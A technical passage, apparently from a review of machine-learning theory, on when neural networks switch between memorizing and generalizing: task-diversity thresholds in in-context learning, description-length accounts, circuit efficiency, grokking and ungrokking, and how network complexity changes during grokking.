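Suppose the penalty is 5 nats, the loss gap is 0.0001 nats and γ is 1. The fraction in brackets is then 50,000. With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the switch comes after 2.5 billion steps. The table shows how strongly the switch time depends on α.

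| α | Switching time (steps) | Switching time if the loss gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 68 million | 215 million |
| 0.5 | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
| 0.6 | 559 billion | 3.2 trillion |

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the switching time by more than 200. Refitting γ would offset some of this within the range of the data, but not far beyond it. A formula that fits 100,000 steps almost perfectly could therefore be very inaccurate at a billion steps.

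The switch is also gradual. In the example with α = 0.5, the memorizing predictor's weight reaches 5% after 400 million steps and 95% only after 6.4 billion.

For any α below 1, n* is finite as long as the loss gap is positive. Wurgaft and colleagues note that n* can approach infinity as the two predictors become indistinguishable, but for a finite set of tasks the predictors always differ at least slightly. Their derivation doesn't cover α above 1, where the total evidence from an endless run would be finite. With α = 1.5, all the steps together would supply only 2.6 times as much evidence as the first. A large enough penalty would then keep the simple solution in place forever.

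### Why more tasks delay the switch so much

The formula predicts that n* grows faster than linearly with the task diversity D, because of the shrinking loss gap and the discounting of later steps. The penalty itself grows more slowly than D when β is below 1, since the memorizing predictor's table grows in proportion to D and the formula raises the table's size to the power β.

Suppose doubling D raises the penalty by a fifth and halves the loss gap. The fraction in brackets then grows by a factor of 2.4. If all steps counted equally, n* would grow by the same factor, but with α = 0.5 it grows by a factor of almost 6.

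Two regression experiments seem to show growth slower than proportional to the number of tasks, D. Raventós and colleagues recorded the step at which their smaller transformers came closest to ridge regression. That step grew roughly as D^0.47 up to 1,024 tasks, so doubling D increased it by less than 40%. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the loss on new tasks reached its lowest point about 12 times later with 256 tasks than with 16, a 16-fold increase in D.

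These turning points differ from n*. In the formula, the weight on the memorizing predictor rises from the first step, so there is no moment of closest approach to ridge regression. A real network has one because it is still learning ridge regression when it starts to memorize. The rising learning rate in Carroll and colleagues' runs also complicates the comparison. The sum of the learning rate over all steps up to the turning point was about 130 times as large with 256 tasks as with 16. Measured this way, the delay grows much faster than D.

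### The test with urns

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in the balls-and-urns setting, with eight types of ball and sequences of 128 draws. They trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps. To observe the switch with more urns, they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The observed switching times grew faster than linearly with the number of urns and mostly matched the formula, but the switches at the two highest numbers of urns came later than predicted.

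The experimenters attribute the late switches to the learning rate. They annealed it during these runs, lowering it in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, to avoid the early plateaus that some networks reach at a constant rate. The idea comes from a 1984 result by Stuart and Donald Geman on Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. The sampler is much more likely to end at the most probable state if its temperature falls slowly enough. Wurgaft and colleagues call the parallel with neural networks very rough. They think the benefit of annealing wears off in long runs, which would slow the approach to memorizing.

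The benefit was also sensitive to the training schedule. In linear regression, annealing worked with a learning-rate warm-up of 500 steps but largely failed with one of 5,000. Some conditions under which it worked in a short run led to a plateau in a longer one.

The learning-rate schedule may be a simpler explanation for the late switches. Under this schedule, the learning rate after 10 million steps is only a tenth of what it was after 100,000. The sum of the learning rates grows like the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times longer allows only about ten times as much movement. The fitted discount α may therefore partly reflect this slowdown rather than how much the network learns from an example.

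The test therefore supports the prediction that n* grows faster than linearly, since both misses were late. It gives less support to the exact formula, which did worst in the longest runs, the ones that matter most for whether a simple solution can last.

### Wider networks memorize sooner

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks memorized sooner and at higher task diversity. The fitted exponent β fell roughly exponentially with width, which suggests that the complexity penalty is weaker in larger networks.

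A small change in β has a large effect on when the switch happens. In the earlier example, where the predictors compressed to 4,000 and about 20,400 bits, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 cuts the penalty from 5.3 nats to 2.8. With α = 0.5, the switch then comes in just over a quarter of the time it took with β = 0.3.

If β kept falling toward zero, very wide networks would have no bias toward the simpler predictor. The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues suggest that the trend stops. In their small four-layer transformer, adding width or depth raised the number of tasks needed for lasting generalization. In their eight-layer transformer, extra width made no difference. Stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed, as expected if it penalizes complexity, but it also made the networks less accurate.

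### The dispute over the threshold

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above a certain task diversity, more training never leads to memorizing. They trained their eight-layer transformer for the same number of steps but with two or four times as many sequences per step. The extra data moved the network away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. The threshold was in the same place when they doubled the number of steps instead.

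To check whether the runs were too short, Raventós and colleagues trained the small transformer for 2 million steps, four times the usual length. Its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Above the threshold, the learning curves closely resembled those of a network that received a new task for every sequence. For the eight-layer transformer, networks trained on many tasks also lay in the same basin of the loss surface as a network trained on unlimited tasks, while large barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. Raventós and colleagues inferred a real difference in learning dynamics, though they acknowledged that their runs were finite and their learning rate decayed.

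Wurgaft and colleagues titled an appendix as a refutation of this claim. As evidence, they cite the regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks that were still approaching ridge regression, in which relative distance rose over all 100,000 steps.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a network's output is ridge regression's output moved a fraction a of the way toward dMMSE's, plus some unrelated error. If distance means mean squared difference, the relative distance is exactly a, regardless of the unrelated error, but the absolute distance from ridge regression depends on both. For example, suppose the distance between ridge regression and dMMSE is 1. If a rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the mean square of the unrelated error falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the network's distance from ridge regression drops from 0.21 to 0.14, even though its output has moved three times as far toward dMMSE's.

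A network can therefore start memorizing while its distance from ridge regression is still falling, and the measure Raventós and colleagues used could have missed this. But the appendix does not show that the drift reaches halfway, or that it occurs above their threshold. The networks differed, the noise variance was only an eighth as large, and 512 tasks is well below either of the original thresholds.

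### Why might a network never leave?

Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations for why their transformers never left ridge regression with 362 or more tasks, but don't settle on one.

The network may be too small to memorize the tasks. If its best approximation of dMMSE has a higher loss than ridge regression, switching would increase the loss. Storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 362 tasks amount to 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights. But the network must also compare the context with every stored task, which may be harder. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity probably plays some role.

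In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) study a much smaller model whose whole course of training they can calculate. It has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention mechanism. For eight-dimensional tasks, only 72 of its weights affect the prediction, which is how many numbers it takes to specify nine tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention models cannot express dMMSE. Such a model can therefore never switch to dMMSE, and the simple solution lasts forever.

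Training may also have ended too soon. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks were still improving very slowly on their training tasks when they stopped. Carroll and colleagues object that the turning points near the threshold came early, at step 29,700 of 150,000 with 256 tasks, so runs with slightly more tasks should have had time to switch. But their figures are also consistent with a slow switch. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900 and never got that low again. This could be noise in a flat curve or the start of a drift like the one in Wurgaft and colleagues' runs.

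The network may also lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the late fall in λ, when many weights may shrink to zero. If this shrinkage makes further learning difficult, even many more training steps would have little effect.

Finally, gradient descent may simply not follow the Bayesian posterior here. Carroll and colleagues call this possibility "non-Bayesian pre-training".

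Markov chains provide the best evidence for a true threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* measured the time between the appearance of the generalizing predictor and its loss to the memorizing one. As the number of chains D approached a finite threshold D_c, this time grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(D_c - D)^2}$$

so it would become infinite at D_c. The paper hypothesizes that above D_c the network generalizes indefinitely, because it can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the individual chains. That would be a limit on capacity, though one that depends on the particular circuit the network uses and not just on its number of weights.

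### What would longer runs show?

No training run can prove that a solution is permanent, because a longer run could still show that it was temporary. The fourfold extension of training by Raventós and colleagues was also a weaker test than it may seem. If doubling D multiplies the switching time by 5.8, as in the example above, training four times as long raises the highest diversity at which a network switches by a factor of only 1.7. They located the threshold only to within a factor of two, so they could have missed such a shift. Raising the threshold eightfold would take about 190 times as much training.

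Switching times just below the suspected threshold would be more informative. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 tasks and going from 500 to 750 makes the generalizing phase four times as long. If the phase's length becomes infinite at the threshold, going from 750 to 875 should make it four times as long again. If the length instead grows as a power of D, the second increase should be only about 1.7-fold.

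Longer runs would not distinguish lack of capacity from lost plasticity, since the network would keep the simple solution in both cases. Starting training from weights that already implement dMMSE for a high-diversity pool could distinguish them. If the network kept those weights and had a lower loss than ridge regression, it would have the capacity to memorize, and the obstacle would be reaching that solution through training.

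## When is a rule cheaper to describe than a table of memorized answers?

A rule becomes cheaper than a table of answers once the training set is large enough, because the table gets longer with every example and the rule does not. This comparison comes from minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) put it in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, the best model M is the one that minimizes

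$$C(M) + H(\text{data}\mid M)$$

where C(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and H is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. An extra bit of model is worth its cost if it saves more than one bit of data. This is the Bayesian trade-off with a simplicity prior, expressed in bits.

### How many bits does a network cost?

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied MDL to networks by imagining a sender and a receiver. Both can see the inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains a network and transmits a two-part code, which consists of the network's weights followed by the corrections needed to make its outputs correct.

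The length of a network's description depends on the code for its weights. If the sender and receiver agree to treat the weights as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and fixed width, the length of the code for the weights is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of their squares. Minimizing the total description length then amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp consider this a crude form of minimum description length (MDL) because it encodes every weight with the same precision, even where a rough value would do.

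Their improved code adds noise to the weights and counts only the bits needed to keep the predictions accurate. The sender picks exact values at random within the noise. The receiver can later work out which random bits the sender used, so those bits are subtracted from the message length. If the agreed distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight near zero tolerates noise of 0.1, that weight takes about 2.6 bits instead of the usual 32.

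Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well such codes compress the labels of two standard ten-class image datasets.

| Code | Bits for 60,000 MNIST labels | Bits for 50,000 CIFAR10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | Over 8.6 million | Over 428 million |
| Noisy weights | 22,000 to 24,000 | 89,000 |
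| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The prequential code gave the shortest descriptions, and it never transmits the weights. Both parties start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits a few labels without a model, both parties train on them, and the trained network then helps to encode the next few labels. If the parties retrain after every example, the total length is

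$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where p_{i−1} is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. Subtracting the final network's log loss on the same labels leaves the cost of learning the model. A model is therefore simple in this sense if the network can learn it from few examples.

The total code length includes all of the early losses, as it did for the complex model of *Dorian Gray*. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR10 network predicted better than chance after about 1,000 images, but its total code length stayed above that of random guessing until about 5,000.

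### In-context learning as compression

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that a transformer trained to predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones minimizes this same sum. The context is the growing training set, and the network makes each prediction with the model it has inferred so far. Next-item prediction therefore rewards a network for inferring simple models from short contexts.

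Elmoznino and colleagues compared a network trained to predict new examples with a control trained to predict the answer to an example already in its context, which rewards fit alone. Both networks had to compress the context into a short vector, so the control could not look up the answer. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The network trained to predict new examples generalized better from short contexts, and the two did equally well with long ones. The minimum description length (MDL) principle predicts this pattern because fit dominates the total description length when there are many examples.

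Success on familiar kinds of task did not guarantee success on others. GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, did worse at Mastermind than a baseline that only tracked how often each label occurred.

This result concerns the model a network infers within one context, whereas a strategy switch changes how the network infers models. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description of the data must also include the learner. In the regression experiments, dMMSE gives a shorter prequential code than ridge regression on the training tasks, but it requires a longer program when there are many tasks. The next-item loss doesn't include the length of that program, so it cannot explain why a transformer would ever use ridge regression instead. Some other penalty on the network itself must favor ridge regression.

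### The table and the rule in modular addition

Suppose a network has to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, and the sender and receiver both know which ones are in the training set. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so memorizing it takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits. A training set with 30% of the pairs contains 3,831 answers, and a table of them takes about 26,100 bits.

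Suppose also that the rule for modular addition takes 5,000 bits to describe. Neither strategy makes mistakes on the training set, so only the lengths of their descriptions matter. The rule and the table are equally long at 5,000/6.82, or about 733 examples. With 3,831 examples, the rule is about 21,100 bits shorter.

If the answers are random, no code is likely to shorten the table much. Blier and Ollivier prove that the chance of saving more than 11 bits on a list of random labels is below 1 in 1,000, however long the list. DeMoss and colleagues observe that a lookup table does not compress the data at all, because it only moves the bits from the data into the model. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests using this lack of compression as a test for memorization, since the length of a lookup strategy's description grows linearly with the number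 of distinct examples.

The answers in modular addition follow a pattern, and a table can use part of it by storing one answer for both a + b and b + a. The same training set then needs only about 3,260 entries, or 22,200 bits, and the break-even point rises to about 755 examples.

The figure of 5,000 bits is an assumption. In Python, the rule is "(a+b)%113", which takes nine characters, or 72 bits, and is shorter than a table of 11 or more memorized answers. A neural network has no built-in modulo operation, so transformers that learn this task typically represent each number as a set of angles, add the angles, and convert the result back into a number. Each of these steps requires suitable weights.

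*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes compress every data set as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. The table's length eventually exceeds any such constant, so with enough data the choice of code does not affect which strategy has the shorter description. The choice does affect the break-even point, which rises by 147 examples for every 1,000 bits added to the rule.

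Real networks may not memorize the way a table does. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained image classifiers on data with randomized labels or pixels. The number of passes through the data needed to memorize every example sometimes fell as the data set grew. Storing each answer separately would not obviously produce this effect. However, the result concerns training effort and does not change the minimum number of bits needed per random answer.

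### Why the two switches go in opposite directions

More data favors the rule in modular addition, but it favors the memorizing predictor in task mixtures such as in-context regression. Minimum description length (MDL) explains both results by separating the fixed number of bits needed to describe a strategy from the number of bits each new example adds.

| Setting | Strategy | Fixed cost | Cost of each new example |
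|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Table of answers | Almost none | 6.82 bits |
| Modular addition | Rule | 5,000 bits | None |
| Task mixture | Generalizing predictor | Its program | Its log loss |
| Task mixture | Memorizing predictor | Its program and a table of D tasks | A lower log loss |

In each setting, more data favor the strategy that needs fewer bits per example. The table of 64 tasks from the file-compression example takes 16,384 bits however many sequences arrive. If it saved 0.1 bits per sequence, the total savings would match the table's size after about 164,000 sequences. But if every sequence came from a new task, the table would grow by 256 bits with each one, more than it could save on that sequence.

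This resolves the puzzle of direction, because a table of answers is the simple strategy that compresses poorly, like guessing, while a table of tasks is the complex strategy that compresses well.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this account on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's color was an easy clue but less reliable than its shape. In some experiments the images also contained a very reliable clue, a watermark from a fixed bank of random patterns. Using the watermarks required memorizing the bank, much as dMMSE requires memorizing a pool of tasks.

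With the watermarks present, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate data set sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones. With a larger bank, this switch took more data. When color competed with shape, more data made the networks switch to shape. Across all conditions, the predicted and observed data set sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976, though the networks changed more gradually than the theory implies.

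This is good evidence for the trade-off, but it does not independently test whether networks are biased toward short programs, because Marty and colleagues used a prequential code to estimate each clue's description length from how quickly networks learned that clue alone. The experiment therefore shows that learning speeds measured separately can predict which clue a network will use when several are available.

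### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument but measure complexity by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Hinton and van Camp's crude code connects this norm to description length, but Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) object in *Grokking as Compression* that the norm has no natural interpretation as information.

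In this account, a circuit is a mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores the network converts into a probability for each answer. Once a circuit gets every training answer right, scaling up its logits makes it more confident and lowers the loss. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. When two circuits fit the training data, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

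Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed tables of outputs, only one of which was correct on the test data. Training could only adjust how strongly each table contributed. When the correct table had half the norm of the other but was slower to learn, the test loss fell after a delay. When it had twice the norm, the test loss never fell. When both were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

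A memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new example, whereas a generalizing circuit already handles new examples. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorization to become less efficient as the training set grows. They also expected the two circuits to be equally efficient at some critical training set size. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, because it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

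The main tests of these ideas used one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Some networks were trained on random labels, so that they could only memorize. To isolate generalization, others were trained on large data sets and kept only if their logits came almost entirely from the rule with angles. As the data set grew, memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, but generalizing networks did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

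Unlike an ordinary prior, weight decay does not lose influence as new data arrive. Varma and colleagues' training objective adds a fixed multiple of the squared weight norm to the average loss. Over n examples, the total penalty therefore grows in proportion to n, as does the benefit of a better fit. This may be why in-context learning persisted when Singh and colleagues penalized large weights. Varma and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that weight decay favors copying from the context because that circuit is more efficient on a large data set.

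### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The critical size implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if the training set shrinks enough. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until the networks answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a small subset of the table. They tried seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten random seeds for each size.

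On the smallest training sets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The transition was sharp and occurred at the same set size for different strengths of weight decay. Networks trained on other arithmetic and symmetry tasks also ungrokked, and for most of these tasks changing the strength of weight decay did not move the transition.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for the account, because the networks lose a rule they already had even though no new example contradicted it. If networks merely needed time to find the rule, we would not expect them to lose it later. The transition lies fairly close to the 733 examples calculated above, but this is a coincidence because the calculation assumed a value for the rule's description length.

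Near the critical size, a network might also keep both circuits and reach only moderate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but does not require it. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended in this state. Others were in it only temporarily. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million passes through the training set, then rose to 100%. The six might also have generalized fully with more training, so they are weaker evidence than the ungrokking runs.

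The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that began with the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an "oversimplified concept". In their ungrokking runs, networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on the same data, so training from scratch had not found the best solution available.

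A larger gap is that the account relies on weight decay, even though Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect, but they did not test this.

Later experiments mostly fit the idea that true and random labels differ in how much it takes to describe them. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), delayed generalization came sooner when the training set grew from 1,000 to 60,000 digit images, but later when it included added images with random labels. The evidence on weight decay is less clear. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that networks with weight decay below about 1 failed to generalize regardless of training time, whereas Varma and colleagues expect weaker weight decay only to slow generalization. But the runs lasted at most 150,000 steps,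 so some of these networks may have needed more time.

### Why the cheaper strategy can take so long to appear

Description length and circuit efficiency determine which strategy is preferable for a given data set, but not when training will reach it. With 3,831 pairs, describing the rule takes 21,100 fewer bits than describing the table. This is true from the first training step, yet networks trained on sets of this kind memorize the answers first. The calculation can give a switching time for task mixtures, but not here, because the training set is fixed.

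Varma and colleagues explain the delay in grokking by assuming that the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, but they don't explain why. They also note that the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* instead fits a power law in which halving the training data makes generalization take about four times as long. A power law gives a finite time for every data set size, so it cannot hold below a critical size at which networks stop generalizing.

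More data does not always speed up generalization. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even) in which networks generalized from smaller data sets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed. The larger data set should have favored the rule more strongly.

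## What happens to a network's complexity when it goes from memorizing to a rule?

In most grokking experiments, a network's complexity rises while it memorizes and falls around the time it starts to generalize, as we would expect if a short rule replaces a long table of answers. But the exact timing depends on how complexity is measured, and networks did not generalize sooner in experiments that forced them to be simpler.

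### Compressing the weights

DeMoss and colleagues measured a network's complexity as the size of a compressed copy of it. Compressing the weights directly with bzip2 gave nearly the same file size throughout training, because the weights still contain much of their initial randomness. The researchers therefore removed unimportant detail first, by rounding the weights and replacing weight matrices with approximations of lower rank (the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts). They searched for the combination that gave the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than a fixed tolerance. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from compressing the weights directly.

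The tolerance in the main experiments was 1 nat. If a network has memorized its training set almost perfectly, its compressed copy can therefore give the right answers a typical probability as low as 37%, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Other tolerances changed the file sizes but not the overall pattern.

The experiments used small transformers trained on 20% or 30% of the equations for each of the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. In networks trained with some pressure against complexity (regularization), the file size rose during memorization and fell during generalization for every operation. Networks without regularization stayed complex and never generalized.

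Part of this fall in complexity may come from the regularizer. The networks in the main results were trained with weight decay, noisy weights and a penalty that pushes weight matrices toward low rank, and low rank is one of the properties the compression method exploits. Weight decay alone also produced grokking, but the final networks were less compressible. When DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity by rounding alone, they no longer saw the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained only with weight decay.

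### Counting linear mappings

The linear mapping number of Liu, Zhong and Tegmark measures the function a network computes instead of its weights. It estimates how many different linear functions the network uses for different inputs. Liu and colleagues take two inputs, move in a straight line from one to the other, and measure how straight the path of the outputs is. Repeating this for every pair gives a matrix of similarities. If q₁, q₂, … are the sizes of its eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one, then

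$$\text{LMN} = 2^{-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i}$$

If the inputs form three equal groups and the network uses one linear function for each, the result is 3.

One study trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on XOR (a comparison of two binary digits) for five pairs of digits at once. In all three tasks, the complexity measure fell steadily between memorization and full generalization. For addition, this period lasted from about step 200 to step 7,600. The measure also followed the test loss more closely than the weight norm did. However, only the first hidden layer showed this steady fall, while the values for the other layers leveled off soon after memorization.

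After the XOR network had generalized, its linear mapping number unexpectedly rose from 15 to 20 and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can handle each pair of digits as four separate cases, or as three if it treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike. Five pairs would then need 20 or 15 mappings. If they are right, the network briefly switched to a more complex rule even though its accuracy was already perfect. They did not examine the network's weights to check this.

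Runs that fail to generalize are a useful control for whether long training alone reduces complexity. *Less is More* (2025) estimated how many dimensions a network's internal representations of the training data occupy locally. On modular addition, this number rose over the first few thousand steps of every run. It then dropped significantly in the runs that grokked, but stayed mostly flat in the two runs with the least training data, which did not grok.

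### The local learning coefficient during grokking

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, made early estimates of λ for this kind of task. In networks that had learned addition modulo p, λ grew in proportion to p and was within a factor of two of the theoretical value. In networks trained on random tables, which can only be memorized, λ grew roughly with p², as does the number of table entries. For p up to 25, λ in these networks was close to the number of memorized answers plus a constant.

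They also estimated λ during training. These estimates used only training data but closely followed the test loss. A commenter on the post objected that the curve had no clear feature where generalization began, and that falling training loss could explain the rise in λ. Panickssery and Vaintrob note that estimates made before training finishes have no exact theoretical meaning.

Cullen and colleagues ran a much larger test, using networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their input. They trained the networks on 40% of the 2,809 equations in addition modulo 53, with very weak weight decay, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

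Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the held-out equations stayed low for a long time. The estimated λ rose to a peak before the network generalized, then fell as held-out accuracy rose. It kept falling for a while after both accuracies had leveled off. The estimates used only training data, so the fall cannot be a direct effect of lower test error. The pattern was similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight-decay strengths.

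Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalization and lowered the peak in λ. Cullen and colleagues offer the interpretation that larger steps steer training away from complex solutions, but they do not derive it.

The height of the curve is much less reliable than its shape. Changing only the sampler's settings changed estimates for the same trained network by orders of magnitude, so the researchers kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. The shape may also depend on the network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a smooth decline in λ for another network trained on addition modulo 53. It also used a different measure, the number of features the network represents, which dropped sharply when the network generalized.

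### Do the formulas predict a fall?

Cullen and colleagues also apply their formulas for λ to grokking, which they describe as a move from a memorizing solution with high λ to a generalizing one with low λ. But for their own experiment, the formulas give the memorizing solution a lower λ than the generalizing one.

The memorizing formula describes a network whose first layer stays at its random starting values while the second layer fits the answers. For K hidden neurons, it gives

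$$\frac{p(2p-1)}{2} \le \lambda_{\text{mem}} \le \frac{pK}{2}$$

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is between about 2,800 and 27,100. For a typical generalizing solution that uses the whole network, the formula is

$$\lambda_{\text{gen}} = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

which is about 80,900, or three times the highest memorizing value.

A trained network may not be typical in this sense, since several neurons could do the same job. Cullen and colleagues allow for this by replacing K with the number of distinct neurons. Each distinct neuron then adds 79 to λ, so the generalizing value drops below 27,100 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons, about a third, are distinct. We could be certain that the generalizing λ is lower only if it were below the lowest memorizing value, which would require at most 35 distinct neurons.

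The typical value is too high for this task. The loss depends only on the network's 53 outputs for each of 2,809 inputs, 148,877 numbers in total. At an ordinary solution, λ cannot exceed half of that, about 74,400. The formula gives a value above this limit because it also counts changes to the network that would matter only for inputs that never occur.

The two formulas are also not directly comparable, because the memorizing formula counts only changes to the second layer, while the generalizing one counts changes to both. Letting the first layer vary could raise the memorizing value, so the calculation shows only that the formulas don't establish the claimed order, not that memorizing is simpler.

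The scaling experiments also leave open whether λ falls. Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ grew linearly with both p and K, as their generalizing formula predicts, but the upper limit for memorizing, pK/2, grows linearly with both too. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ increased only slightly when they made their network more than three times as large. The evidence for a fall in λ therefore comes from the measured curves and the comparison with random tables.

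### A deeper transformer and an artificial model

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, looked for the same fall in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal-sized groups by value and divided the resulting grid into four-by-four blocks. They estimated the length of the shortest program that produces each distinct block, then summed these estimates to get a complexity score, adding a small amount for repeated blocks. Shrinking all the weights equally would not change the score, because the groups depend only on the order of the weights.

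The score stayed high up to step 1,000, then dropped sharply by step 10,000 as the network generalized. By step 100,000, skipping the attention heads in the middle third of the layers hardly changed the network's accuracy, while skipping those in the early or late layers destroyed accuracy.

To explain the drop, Zhang and colleagues built a simple artificial model with a p × p table of weights, one for each pair of frequencies in the two inputs. Its training objective includes a penalty of β log n for every nonzero weight, where β sets the strength. Memorizing needs about p² nonzero weights, or 9,409, while the rule for addition needs only 97. They compare the free energies

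$$F_{\text{mem}} \approx \beta p^2\log n, \qquad F_{\text{rule}} \approx n\varepsilon + \beta p\log n$$

where ε is the error that remains while the rule is still imperfect. They argue that memorizing wins when n is small and the rule wins when n is large. But nε grows faster than log n, so with a constant ε the formulas favor the rule first and memorizing later. That is the order of transient generalization and the reverse of grokking. Grokking would require ε to shrink as training continues, and the formulas do not explain when that happens.

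Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's sharp transition comes from the penalty they built into it. They call the free-energy interpretation a "mechanistic hypothesis" about transformers, not a proof about gradient descent. Their link between n and training time is only a heuristic.

### Does the fall cause generalization?

DeMoss and colleagues regard the change in complexity as the central mechanism of grokking. If so, complexity should fall before or during the rise in test accuracy, and making a network simpler should help it generalize. Later studies tested both predictions, mostly with effective rank, which counts the directions in which a matrix acts and gives weaker directions less weight. A matrix that acts equally strongly in ten directions has an effective rank of 10.

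*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that the effective rank of the embedding (the layer that turns each number into a vector) continued to fall long after generalization. In simple feedforward networks, it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle, and its value at generalization was three to five times its final value. The delay depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the fall was complete when the network generalized, but adding a normalization layer reduced this to 25%.

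Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Every network memorized its training set within 250 steps, but those that grokked didn't reach 95% test accuracy until between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the tracked matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The total fall was about 60% in networks that grokked and 15% to 23% in networks that only memorized.

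| Study | Measure | Timing of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Linear mapping number | Between memorization and full generalization |
| DeMoss and colleagues | Compressed file size | During generalization |
| Cullen and colleagues | λ from training data | From a peak before generalization until after it |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank of one weight matrix | Fastest about 900 steps after 95% test accuracy |
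| Truong | Effective rank of the embedding | Partly or mostly after generalization, depending on the architecture |

Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of a matrix throughout training. The usual way to do this is to write the matrix as a product of two thinner ones, which by itself changes how the network learns. They therefore compared each limited network with one that used the same product form at full rank. The trained solution needed at most 13 directions in each matrix, so limits of 32, 24 and 16 left room for it, but none of these limits on the tracked matrix made the networks generalize sooner on average. Limiting the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing at all. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause.

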